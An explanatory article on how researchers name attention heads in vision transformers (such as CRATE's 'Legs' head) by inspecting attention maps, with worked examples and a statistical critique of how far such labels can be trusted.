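# Naming attention heads in vision transformers by eye, and how far the names can be trusted

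## What is an attention head, and what does a label such as "legs" claim about it?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The squares exchange information through attention heads, with several heads in each layer and often more than a hundred in a model. For any image, a researcher can draw a heatmap of where a head takes its information from. For some heads, the bright area seems to fall on the same kind of thing in image after image, and researchers have named those heads after what it falls on. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) named one head "Legs" in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*. Their model was CRATE, a transformer variant whose designers derived each layer from an explicit compression objective.

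A one-word name such as "legs" can mean several quite different things, and whether it is right depends on which one we mean. To tell them apart, we need to know what a head computes.

### From picture to tokens

The standard design comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They took the transformer, until then mainly an architecture for text, and fed it pieces of images in place of words. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into squares of P by P pixels, gives

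$$N = HW / P^2$$

patches. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels and P = 16, that is 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. A learned matrix converts those numbers into a vector of some fixed length D, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. Without that addition, attention would treat the patches as an unordered heap. The vector that results is a token.

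The model then puts one extra token, called [CLS] (short for "class"), at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no region of the image and starts as the same learned vector for every image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes its purpose as aggregating information from the entire sequence. In a classifier of this type, the final decision depends only on the last state of [CLS], so any information in the patches that matters to the decision has to reach [CLS]. With [CLS] included, the sequence has 197 tokens. CRATE's "legs" head belongs to a model with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which give a finer grid of 28 by 28 and a total of 785 tokens.

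Each layer updates the tokens in two steps. An attention step lets tokens draw on one another, and then a small network (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both steps add to what the token already held:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard range. A token at any depth is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper on language models. Every layer reads from the stream through a matrix and writes to it by addition, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

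The final [CLS] state is a sum that includes exactly what each head added to it as a separate term, which makes it easier to study a single head. But later layers respond nonlinearly to the whole sum, so a head that supplies a tenth of the sum need not account for a tenth of the model's behaviour.

### What one head computes

A head has three learned matrices, and it applies each of them to every token x:

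$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The results are the token's query, key and value. Queries and keys settle how much each token draws from each other token. Values are what it draws. The weight that token i places on token j is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The division by √d goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training gets hardly any signal.

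With the weights in hand, the head forms a weighted sum of the values and sends it through one more matrix:

$$r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

The vector h is the head output, and the layer adds it to token i. The usual formula stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals running each head independently and adding the outputs. In the Base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, tokens have length 768 and each layer has 12 heads, so d is 64 and each head divides its scores by 8. The model has 12 layers, for a total of 144 heads.

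Suppose a picture of a horse has only three patches, one showing a leg, one the flank and one some grass. Let d be 4, and let the query of the [CLS] token be (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys are made up.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 |
| Flank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 |
| Grass | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 |
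| [CLS] itself | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −2 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.475, gives the weights. Researchers would say that this head "attends" to the leg, meaning only that the weight there is large.

Each token also has a value, limited here to two numbers to keep the sum short. The values are (4, 0) for the leg, (0, 4) for the flank, and (0, 0) for the grass and for [CLS]. The weighted sum is 0.644 × (4, 0) + 0.237 × (0, 4), or about (2.58, 0.95). The matrix W_O maps this sum back to the full token length, and the layer adds the result to [CLS].

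In CRATE, Yu and colleagues use a single matrix per head instead of the standard transformer's separate matrices for query, key and value. The same projected vector therefore determines both how much weight a patch gets and what the patch contributes, whereas in a standard head these can depend on entirely different features of the patch.

### From a row of weights to a heatmap

With 197 tokens, a head produces a table of 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights for each image. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides this table into regions: [CLS] to itself, [CLS] to the patches, the patches to [CLS], and the patches to each other. An attention map normally shows the 196 weights from [CLS] to the patches, which come from a single row.

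To draw the attention map, we lay out the 196 numbers in reading order on a 14 by 14 grid, so that the cell in row i and column j gets number m = (i − 1) × 14 + j. Patch 100, for example, goes in row 8, column 2. We then colour each cell by its weight and stretch the grid over the image. Yu and colleagues compute the softmax for their maps over the patches alone, leaving out the weight of [CLS] on itself. In the toy case, this would change the three patch weights to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the map would look much the same.

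If a head spread its weight evenly, every patch would get 1/196, or about 0.005. A patch with a weight of 0.05 has about ten times that and will probably look bright on the map, even though 95 percent of the head's weight is elsewhere.

An attention map can mislead in several ways even when the software draws it correctly. Most importantly for the meaning of a label, the map shows only one head's attention weights for one image and omits the values and the matrix W_O.

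### Three claims behind one word

Calling a head "legs" may simply mean that it attends to legs. More precisely, this is a claim about part selectivity, which is how much more weight the head places on a part than the part's area and position would predict. If legs cover 20 of the 196 patches, a head with even weights gives them about 10 percent of its weight, which wouldn't justify the name. If they get 60 percent, their area doesn't explain it. A "legs" head must also be content-relevant, meaning that its weights depend on what is in the image. Li and colleagues distinguish such heads, for example those that attend only to patches with the target object, from content-agnostic heads, whose pattern stays the same whatever the image shows.

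The name may also mean that the head's output carries information about legs. Someone who had only the vector that the head adds to [CLS] could then tell whether the image contains legs, or perhaps how many there are or what kind. The map does not establish this because, as Elhage and colleagues stress, which tokens a head takes information from is completely separable from what information it takes.

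The toy head's attention map can highlight the leg even when the output carries no information about the leg. Suppose we keep the queries and keys but change W_V so that every token has the value (1, 2). The map stays the same, but the weighted sum is now (1, 2) for every possible image, because the weights always add up to 1. The output can also depend on the leg when the map is flat. If we restore the original values and spread the weight evenly over the four tokens, the sum is (1, 1) for the horse and (0, 1) if grass replaces the leg.

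The strongest reading is that the model uses the head's output for something that concerns legs, such as telling a horse from a fish. This is a claim about the head's functional role, and the residual stream can contain information that the model doesn't use. Suppose everything downstream of the toy head depends only on the second of its two numbers. A researcher could still find the 2.58 that came from the leg, but it would not affect the model's answer.

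To find out whether a head makes a difference, researchers have to intervene on the model, usually by ablation. They remove the head's contribution, or replace it with its average over many images, and see what changes. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the averaging version on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The paper separates a component's direct effect, which reaches the final representation without passing through later layers, from its indirect effect, which comes from changing what later layers compute. A head could matter by either route. A drop in accuracy after ablation would show that the head's output mattered for something, but it would take more evidence to show that its role had to do with legs.

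If the model uses information about legs from the head, the head's output must carry that information. This is the only implication among the three claims. A head can attend to legs without its output carrying any information about them, and it can supply information about legs that the model uses without its attention map showing a bright patch there.

Each claim also has a range. It may hold for little beyond the eight or ten pictures in which somebody noticed the pattern, or it may also hold for new pictures with other animals, poses and backgrounds. The label "legs" does not specify whether the legs of a person or a table should count, and a claim that leaves this open is hard to disprove.

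An even broader claim is that the role reappears when someone trains the same architecture again from different random starting weights. The head's number can't be used to find it in the new run, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and swapping two heads along with their matrices would leave the model's computation unchanged. The claim therefore has to be that some head in each training run takes on the role. A new run might instead split the role among several heads or not produce it at all.

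### Why anyone wants such labels

One reason to name heads is debugging. When a classifier labels a photograph of a stool as a dog, an engineer would like to know which of the 144 heads contributed to the mistake, and a list of heads with trustworthy names would be a good place to start. Names could also help with removing unwanted cues. A model may have learned to recognise water birds partly by the water behind them, and if particular heads carry information about the background, an engineer can try switching those heads off. Gandelsman and colleagues intended their head descriptions for this use and for finding images that are alike in some chosen respect, such as colour or texture. Others mainly want to understand how the network works. They would want to know, for example, whether a model trained only to name whole objects has separate units for their parts, even if the finding had no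 practical use.

What must be true of a head for its label to be useful depends on the purpose. If someone uses the head's output to search for similar images, the output only has to carry the right information, whether or not the model uses it. Switching off a head to remove a cue makes sense only if the model relies on that head for the cue, and preferably for little else. An engineer with one finished model can ignore what other training runs would have produced, but a claim that an architecture such as CRATE develops heads for object parts has to hold across training runs, because it also covers models nobody has trained yet.

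## How do researchers find a head for legs, ears or faces by eye?

To name a head by eye, a researcher draws the attention maps of several heads for one image, looks for a map that highlights a recognisable part, and checks whether the same head highlights that part in other images. The check is needed because different heads can attend to different places within one image even if no head consistently attends to the same kind of thing across images.

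### Different heads in one image

Caron and colleagues showed in 2021 that the heads of one layer can attend to different regions of an image. They trained their model with DINO, a method that uses no labels. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same picture, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The training doesn't specify objects or their parts, and [CLS] has no class to predict, despite its name.

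For their figure, they looked at the six heads in the last layer of a small model with 12 layers of six heads each. They gave the model larger images than usual, 480 pixels on a side, so that patches of 8 by 8 pixels formed a 60 by 60 grid and produced finer maps. They assigned each head a colour and painted the places it attended to from [CLS]. The colours fell on different objects or parts of objects. The regions that stood out included a small flag in one picture and some partly hidden bushes in another.

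Caron and colleagues did not name the heads, and the figure gives little reason to. If red, which marks a single head, covers a flag in one picture and a bush in the next, neither "flag" nor "bush" would be a good name for that head.

An appendix has more maps of this kind, for images drawn at random from the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The model had not seen these images in training. Because the draw was random, the authors couldn't favour images with the best-looking maps.

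They also measured how well a head's map matches an object. They turned the heatmap into a mask by keeping the patches with the highest weights until these held 60 percent of the head's total weight, then compared the mask with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the area the mask and object share divided by the area they cover together. If the mask has 50 patches, the object has 40 and they share 30, they cover 60 patches together and the score is 0.5, or 50 percent.

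On the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, a standard image set in which objects are outlined, the DINO model with 8-pixel patches scored 44.7 percent. The same architecture scored 23.7 percent after ordinary training with class labels and 21.8 percent with random weights. With 16-pixel patches, the scores were 45.9 percent for DINO, 27.3 percent for training with labels and 22.0 percent for random weights. Each score comes from whichever head fits the object best. An appendix repeats the 16-pixel figures but gives the threshold as 80 percent of the weight, so one of the two thresholds is presumably an error.

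The large gap between DINO and a random network shows that at least one head separates objects from their surroundings. It is not evidence that any head picks out a part, because the masks were always compared with the whole object. Even a perfect "legs" head would score badly. If an animal covers 100 patches and its legs cover 20 of them, a mask that fits the legs exactly scores 20 percent, about the random network's average.

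The number of heads is a design choice. Caron and colleagues also trained their small model with 8, 12 and 16 heads per layer, keeping the tokens at the same length, and its accuracy in a nearest-neighbour test rose only from 72.8 to 73.8 percent. A researcher who found a head for ears in the 16-head version would have no particular reason to expect one in the 6-head version, where the same work is split among fewer heads.

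### Four heads from CRATE

Yu and colleagues tested whether a model with a different architecture could develop maps like DINO's through ordinary classification training. They trained CRATE for 90 passes through ImageNet-21k, which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. Each image had a label for its class, but none that outlined an animal's legs or identified them as a body part.

To look for meaning in single heads, the researchers passed an image, such as a picture of a horse, through the trained model and drew the attention maps of all heads in the penultimate layer. They used "manual inspection" to select four heads that seemed to have semantic meaning, then drew the maps of the same heads for other images. In the figure's caption, head 0 is "Legs", head 1 is "Body", head 3 is "Face" and head 4 is "Ear". The numbering skips head 2, so they left out at least one head in the layer.

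This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis. Fixing the four heads before looking at other images lets researchers test each name, since head 0 could have attended to a dog's back instead of its legs. Yu and colleagues report that it attended to the legs of different animals.

However, the paper describes the selection in two different ways. In the main text, Yu and colleagues choose the heads from one input image and look at others afterwards. In the caption, they pass a mini-batch (a small set of images processed together) through the model and examine the maps of all heads. If they saw the whole batch when choosing, they could have picked heads that already looked consistent across it, and then they couldn't use the same images to check the names.

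The fourth name also varies. Yu and colleagues call the attention head "Ear" in the caption, but in the main text they write that it captures "the ears and head". The difference matters because another attention head is called "Face". An ear that measures 16 by 24 pixels takes up 6 of the 784 patches, while the animal's whole head might take up 60. If the map is brightest on the ear and fairly bright on the rest of the animal's head, either name is defensible, depending on how bright a patch must be to count. Yu and colleagues give no threshold for this.

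### What a CRATE head compares

CRATE's designers had a theoretical reason to expect heads to specialise, based on how a CRATE head computes attention. Head k uses a single matrix, U_k, with D rows and p columns, where D is the token length and p is much smaller. In the theory, the columns are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Together they span a flat region of the space of possible tokens, called the head's subspace, just as two directions span a plane inside a room. Multiplying a token z by the transpose of U_k gives the p coordinates of its projection onto this subspace, which are the only information the head receives about the token.

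If the columns of Z are all the tokens of an image, the head computes

$$\text{head}_k(Z) = (U_k^\top Z)\,\text{softmax}\big((U_k^\top Z)^\top (U_k^\top Z)\big)$$

The shadows stand in for queries, keys and values alike, and multiplying the result by U_k takes it back to full token length. For the attention map, only the comparison of each patch with [CLS] matters:

$$a_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\big((U_k^\top z_i) \cdot (U_k^\top z_{\text{CLS}})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big((U_k^\top z_j) \cdot (U_k^\top z_{\text{CLS}})\big)}$$

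A patch gets a large weight if its shadow is long and points the same way as the shadow of [CLS].

Suppose each token is a vector of three numbers and the head's subspace consists of the first two, so the head doesn't use the third. If [CLS] is (2, 0, 5), its projection onto the subspace is (2, 0). The patch vectors are made up.

| Patch | Full vector | Shadow | Product with shadow of [CLS] | Weight |
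|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg | (1.5, 0, −4) | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 0.844 |
| Flank | (0, 2, 5) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.042 |
| Grass | (0.5, −1, 5) | (0.5, −1) | 1 | 0.114 |

The leg gets most of the weight, although it is the patch least like [CLS] when all three numbers are counted. Its full product with [CLS] is −17, compared with 25 for the flank and 26 for the grass. A second head whose subspace was the third number alone would give the leg almost no weight and split the rest evenly between flank and grass. Two heads in one layer can therefore produce quite different maps of the same picture.

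The name "Legs" means that, in the p dimensions of head 0, patches showing legs, whether on a horse or a dog, line up with [CLS] much more than other patches do. Each layer of CRATE has its own set of subspaces, so "head 0" identifies a head only if we also know the layer.

The designers assume that tokens lie close to a small number of such subspaces. They derive the attention step as an approximate way to lower the coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the tokens' projections onto the subspaces to a given precision. Similar tokens take fewer bits to describe together, so each layer should move them closer to each other. Each subspace may then collect one kind of content, but training determines the subspaces, and neither the coding rate nor the classification task favors body parts over content such as brown fur or vertical edges.

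The code that Yu and colleagues print with the paper differs from this description in some details. In the code, U_k is an ordinary learned matrix whose columns don't have to be at right angles, and a separate learned matrix converts the result back to full length. The code also divides the products by √p before the softmax, a step that the formula for the maps leaves out. In the toy example, that division would lower the leg's weight from 0.84 to 0.73. The effect is much stronger with the code's default of 64 dimensions per head. The division doesn't change the ranking of the patches, but maps drawn from the printed formula would have brighter peaks than maps of the weights the model uses.

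The same paper also has evidence about legs that doesn't involve choosing a head. Yu and colleagues collected the vectors of all the patches in several images of one class, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. They removed the background and showed the first three directions as red, green and blue. In a picture of a horse, red fell on the leg, so leg patches seem to share something in CRATE's representation. Because the analysis joins the shadows from all heads into one long vector, it can't show whether head 0 is responsible. It also depends on someone looking at the colours and recognising a leg.

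Yu and colleagues draw large conclusions from the four heads. They write in their introduction that each head seems to capture a different semantic part, though the figure shows only a selection of heads. They also say the figure confirms a suggestion by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that a transformer should use equal query, key and value projections to break images down into parts and wholes. To support that, they would need to look for part heads in the same way in a model with separate projections, and find fewer or none. They compare architectures on object segmentation, but not on whether their heads capture parts.

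### Beaks, headlights and a missing wheel

A year before CRATE, *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) named heads after parts of birds and cars. The paper's main aim was to sort a collection of images into categories when only some categories have labelled examples. The bird dataset had 200 species, and the model was given labels for about 1,500 images from 100 of them. It had to group the other 4,500 or so images, which included the 100 species with no labels. The car dataset had 196 models of car, with labels for some images of 98 of them.

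They started from a DINO model with 16-pixel patches and 12 heads per layer, and fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on the new images. This fine-tuning makes the representations of two altered copies of the same image more similar and those of different images less similar. For labelled images, it also makes the representations of images in the same class more similar. A clustering method then forms the categories. On birds, this approach put 51.3 percent of the unlabelled images in the right category, compared with 34.3 percent for plain clustering of the original DINO features. On cars, the figures were 39.0 and 12.8 percent.

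To understand the improvement, Vaze and colleagues plotted the last layer's attention from [CLS] to the 196 patches, before and after fine-tuning. They could not interpret the maps of some heads. From each model, they chose heads "with as focused attention as possible" and showed three. They named those in the model for cars "Windshield", "Headlight" and "Wheelhouse" (the arch around a wheel), and those in the model for birds "Beak", "Head" and "Belly".

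Focus is an odd criterion for finding parts, because a head can concentrate its weight on a few patches that show different things in different images. The names therefore depend on comparing what a head attends to across images. For each dataset, the main figure shows one image from the labelled classes and one from the new classes. An appendix shows the same heads on more images of both kinds, which is better than choosing new heads for each figure. Vaze and colleagues found the maps fairly robust to changes in pose and scale and to distracting objects.

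Vaze and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with the original DINO model. In the original, different attention heads attended to different regions of an image, as Caron and colleagues had found. One often attended to a car's wheel, and another generally attended to birds' heads. But overall, Vaze and colleagues saw relatively little semantic consistency in what a given head picked out from one image to the next. Someone who had seen the maps for only one bird could easily have named three attention heads, but most of those names would probably have failed on the next bird.

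Fine-tuning changed only the model's last block (its last attention step and the MLP after it) and left the earlier DINO layers as they were. If the heads did become more consistent, the change came from retraining that one block on a narrow set of images, and it may not hold for vision transformers in general. Distinguishing beaks from bellies is useful to a model fine-tuned only on birds, because many of the differences between species are in those parts. The names also belong to separate models. Nobody has shown that the car model's head in the same position as the bird model's "beak" head attends to anything comparable.

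One of the car pictures in the appendix shows no wheelhouse, and in that picture the "Wheelhouse" head attended to miscellaneous regions of the car. Vaze and colleagues say the head was forced to do this because the part was not visible. The head's weights sum to 1, so it has to attend to something, but it could put the weight on [CLS] itself instead of on the patches.

"Wheelhouse" may still be a fair description of where the head attends when a wheelhouse is in view. But the head isn't a wheelhouse detector, because a bright area on the map doesn't indicate that the picture contains one. To use the head as a detector, we would need another quantity that drops when the part is missing, such as the total weight on all patches.

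CRATE's maps don't show how much weight a head placed on [CLS], because the weights in each map sum to 1 over the patches alone. If a head placed 0.95 of its weight on [CLS] and 0.01 on one patch of grass, the map would show that patch at 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, which is very bright for a grid of 784 patches. The "Legs" head may therefore produce a bright map for a picture without legs, even if it placed little weight on the patches. Pictures without the named part are easy to find and make a good test of any head label.

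Vaze and colleagues suggest that the model works on new categories because some heads attend to parts, and a species without labels still has a beak and a belly. This is plausible and fits the rise in accuracy, but they did not switch off the named heads to see whether accuracy fell.

### Parts without a head, and heads without a name

A transformer can also represent parts without depending on any single head. Ke, Mo and Yu (2022), in *Learning Hierarchical Image Segmentation for Recognition and by Recognition*, built a model called CAST that replaces square patches with small irregular regions that follow the outlines in the image. It starts with 196 regions and merges similar ones into 64 segments, then 32, 16 and 8. After the model was trained on unlabeled images, some segments matched long ears or thin legs.

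The researchers used a separate program, OVSeg, to name these segments rather than naming them themselves. OVSeg chose each name from a fixed vocabulary of 11 objects and 40 parts. The researchers then compared the results with outlines from PartImageNet, a dataset in which people have marked object parts, so anyone can count the wrong names. CAST's average overlap with the outlines was 29.7 percent for whole objects and 13.2 percent for parts. A standard vision transformer, with its last-layer tokens clustered to form segments, reached 25.3 and 11.7 percent.

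These figures are low for a model whose sample pictures look convincing. In one picture, CAST divides a fish neatly into head, body and fin. Some of the errors will be OVSeg's, because a well-drawn segment with the wrong name counts as a miss. Even so, the fish makes the model look much better at separating parts than its average over the dataset does. Yu and colleagues report no comparable average for "Legs", "Body", "Face" and "Ear".

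Researchers still describe heads by hand. Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined DINOv2, a successor to DINO, to find out which heads a user could remove to save computation. They proposed a new picture of each head, called a Laplace map, which uses the whole table of attention weights instead of only the [CLS] row shown in an ordinary attention map. To make it, they treat the tokens as points in a network and the attention between them as links of varying strength, then look for ways to divide the network into groups with weak links between them. The eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian give each token three numbers, which set the red, green and blue in its colour. Patches of similar colour are ones that the head tends to group together.

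From the maps of one photograph of a dog, Książek and colleagues described about a dozen of the 144 heads in the Base version of the model. They suspected that head 5 in layer 5 identifies the shapes of main objects and that heads 2 and 11 in layer 8 separate the object from the background. In their account, head 3 in layer 11 captures different body parts of the dog. Several heads in early layers seemed to respond to edges or texture, and others lit up only a few patches. (Layers and heads both count from 0, so layer 11 is the last.)

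The descriptions here are broader and more cautiously worded than in the CRATE paper, and no head is called "Ear". If a head captures different body parts, its map colours the dog's parts differently, so the description is about how the head divides up the whole animal. CRATE's "Legs" is about where a single token, [CLS], gets its information. Both kinds of description could be true of the same head, but neither implies the other.

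Książek and colleagues also print the maps of all 144 heads for the dog image, so readers can check whether the described heads stand out from the rest. But readers can't tell from one image whether a head does the same thing in others, and the appendix adds full sets of maps for only two more selected images.

The paper also compares heads numerically. For each of 50,000 ImageNet images, the researchers recorded each head's highest attention weight from [CLS] to any patch. They then measured how strongly these peaks rise and fall together for every pair of heads and sorted the heads into clusters. Most late heads fell into a different cluster from the early ones. This analysis has little bearing on the descriptions, because it uses the height of a peak and ignores its position. A head that peaks on legs and another that peaks on sky would count as similar if both had sharp peaks on the same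 images. The clustering also groups head 3 of layer 11 with heads from much earlier layers, but this head is in the Small model and is not the one that seemed to capture the dog's body parts.

The table compares the inspections behind these names and descriptions.

| Model | Layer | Heads inspected | Images shown | Who judged | Numerical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, Small | Last | 6, none named | Chosen examples, then random COCO images | The authors | Best head's overlap with whole objects; none for parts |
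| CRATE, Base | Penultimate | All in the layer, 4 named | A horse, then other images | The authors, by manual inspection | Best head's overlap with object classes; none for the named parts |
| DINO, Base, before fine-tuning | Last | 12, of which 3 shown for each dataset | The same cars and birds as after fine-tuning | The authors, choosing focused maps | None for the heads |
| DINO, Base, fine-tuned on cars or birds | Last | 12 per model, 3 named in each | One image from labelled and one from new classes per dataset, with more in an appendix | The authors, choosing focused maps | None for the heads |
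| DINOv2, Base | All 12 | 144, about a dozen described | One dog, with two more images in an appendix | The authors | Correlation of peak weights over 50,000 images; none for the descriptions |

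## How much can choosing heads and images by eye mislead?

Anyone who looks through enough attention maps will find a few that seem to follow a body part, even if the heads that produced them don't track body parts at all. The chance of such a false match rises quickly with the number of heads, names and images the researcher can choose from, as an invented example shows.

### Seventy-two chances to be lucky

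Suppose a layer has 12 heads and a researcher is willing to use six names: legs, body, face, ear, tail and back. Any head could get any name, so there are 12 × 6 = 72 possible pairs. None of the heads tracks body parts, but in each image, each head's bright area has a 0.2 probability of landing on a given part by chance. The researcher picks possible names from a first image, then accepts any pair that also fits four more images.

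A single pair fits all four by luck with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The probability that at least one of the 72 pairs does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2^4)^{72} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 percent. If a chance fit has probability 0.4 per image, a single pair passes with probability 0.0256, and some pair passes about 85 percent of the time. A search through all 144 heads of a 12-layer model would turn up a lucky pair 75 percent of the time even at 0.2.

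Names with flexible meanings are one way to get from 0.2 to 0.4, because a name that can mean either "ear" or "ears and head" is easier to match than one that means only "ear".

The formula counts all 72 pairs, so it applies to a researcher who settles on a name only after seeing all the images. Someone who commits to a head and a name after the first image has far fewer chances to get lucky, provided they use the other images only to test that choice. The table compares some cases.

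| What the researcher does | Lucky pass if a chance fit has probability 0.2 | Lucky pass if it has probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes one head and name, then takes the next four images as they come | 0.16% | 2.6% |
| Fixes four heads with one name each, then takes the next four images as they come | 0.6% | 10% |
| Looks at the four images first, then accepts any of the 72 pairs | 11% | 85% |
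| Fixes one head and name, then looks at ten images and shows four that fit | 12% | 62% |

At 0.2, picking four images out of ten misleads about as much as choosing freely among 72 pairs. Checking a head on other images is therefore a good test only if nobody chose those images for how good their attention maps looked.

The example treats all the fits as independent, but they wouldn't be. Some heads in a layer have similar maps, and "ear" and "face" overlap, so 72 pairs amount to fewer than 72 separate chances, which makes a lucky pass less likely. But the images also resemble one another, which makes a lucky pass more likely. If a head always attends to the bottom of the picture and all the animals are standing, a fit on one image makes a fit on the next almost certain, and four images provide little more evidence than one. For photographs of animals, the second effect could easily be larger.

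In one respect, the example overstates how easily luck could explain the CRATE result, because Yu and colleagues named four heads and luck rarely produces that many. Four or more of the 72 pairs would pass about 11 percent of the time at 0.4, and almost never at 0.2. Testing more images also lowers the risk quickly. If the researcher requires a fit on ten further unselected images, the chance that any of the 72 pairs passes is below 1 percent even at 0.4.

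### A score that can switch heads

Yu and colleagues do report a number for CRATE's attention maps, but it doesn't test the "Legs" head or any other fixed head. Like Caron and colleagues, they compare masks made from the maps with outlines of whole objects. Their appendix gives the score for object class m as that of the best-fitting head in the layer:

$$\text{score}_m = \max_k \frac{|S_m \cap A_k|}{|S_m \cup A_k|}$$

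Here S_m is the set of patches that belong to the class, and A_k is the set of patches in head k's mask. The score is then averaged over the classes in each image and over all images. It uses the best head for each class in each image, so the head can differ each time. The invented numbers below show how this affects the score.

| | Horse image | Dog image | Bird image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
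| Head A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Head C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Best head for each image | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The best-head score is 0.60, although no head averages more than 0.37. A model could do well on this measure even if none of its heads behaved consistently. The appendix's justification for taking the maximum is that the heads of a layer correspond to different semantic features. This already assumes that heads specialise, so a good score can't be evidence that they do.

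The highest score also rises with the number of heads. If each head's score on an image were a random number between 0 and 0.4, a single head would average 0.20, the best of six would average 0.34, and the best of twelve would average 0.37.

The score still works for comparing models with the same number of heads, which is how Yu and colleagues use it. On the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC12, the Base version of CRATE scored 23.6 percent and an ordinary vision transformer with the same training scored 19.2 percent. For the Small versions, the scores were 23.9 and 14.1 percent. So some head or other in CRATE outlines the whole object better. But unless Yu and colleagues specify a layer, the score is for the last one, and the named heads are in the layer before it.

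The appendix also describes masks that keep the top 60 percent of the entries in each map, whereas Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60 percent of the weight. Read literally, the description puts 470 of the 784 patches in every mask, so an object of 100 patches could never score above 21 percent. The description may be a mistake, but the two procedures must differ somehow, because Yu and colleagues give the small DINO model with 8-pixel patches a score of 27.0 percent and Caron and colleagues gave it 44.7.

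To turn a best-head score into a test of the head, a researcher can pick the best head on one set of images and report its score on another. The second score will usually be lower. Suppose 12 heads each attend to legs in 40 percent of images, purely by chance, and we try them all on five images. On average, the best head will attend to legs in 3.8 of those images but only two of the next five.

### A statistical test for head roles

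Researchers who study language models have faced the same problem with heads that seem to follow grammar. *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for BERT, a text transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. It considered four roles: attending to nearby words, to grammatically related words, to words in the same sentence, or to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

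For each role, they list the tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The head's score is its average weight on those tokens divided by its average weight on all tokens, so a head that spreads its weight evenly scores 1. The same score can be used for images. If legs cover 20 of 196 patches and receive 60 percent of a head's weight over the patches, the score is (0.6/20) / (1/196), or about 5.9. The score accounts for the area of the legs but not for where they tend to appear in the picture.

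They computed each score on 1,000 texts. A head got the role only if a one-sided test, at the usual 5 percent level, rejected the hypothesis that its true average was 3 or less. One head had a high enough average for the role but failed the test because its scores varied so widely from text to text. Similarly, a vision head may produce a few spectacular attention maps and many poor ones, and a researcher who picks images by eye will tend to show the spectacular ones.

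Pande and colleagues tested every head for every role separately and describe no correction for the number of tests. For one task, 144 heads and four roles make 576 tests, and if every head's true average were exactly at the threshold of 3, about 29 tests would come out positive by luck. This probably did little harm, because heads well below the threshold almost never pass, and few cases were close: only 1.8 percent of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. The threshold is less objective than it seems, because they chose it partly by looking at the same scores and partly because it gave clear-cut results.

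They tried every role on every head, which is the practice most worth copying. When they used nine finer roles, one head in a middle layer qualified for eight of them. On average, 71 percent of the heads that followed grammatical relations also counted as heads for nearby words, because related words are often close together. Someone who had checked only for grammatical subjects might have called such a head the "subject" head without finding its other roles. For CRATE, nobody has reported how well "Body" or "Face" would describe head 0.

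### How well people judge from examples

Psychology experiments can measure how much people learn about part of a network by looking at pictures. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people on units of Inception V1, an image classifier built from convolutions rather than attention. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it strongly. They chose correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When their only example was one strongly activating image, they chose correctly 73 percent of the time, which suggests that a single picture is a poor basis for naming an attention head.

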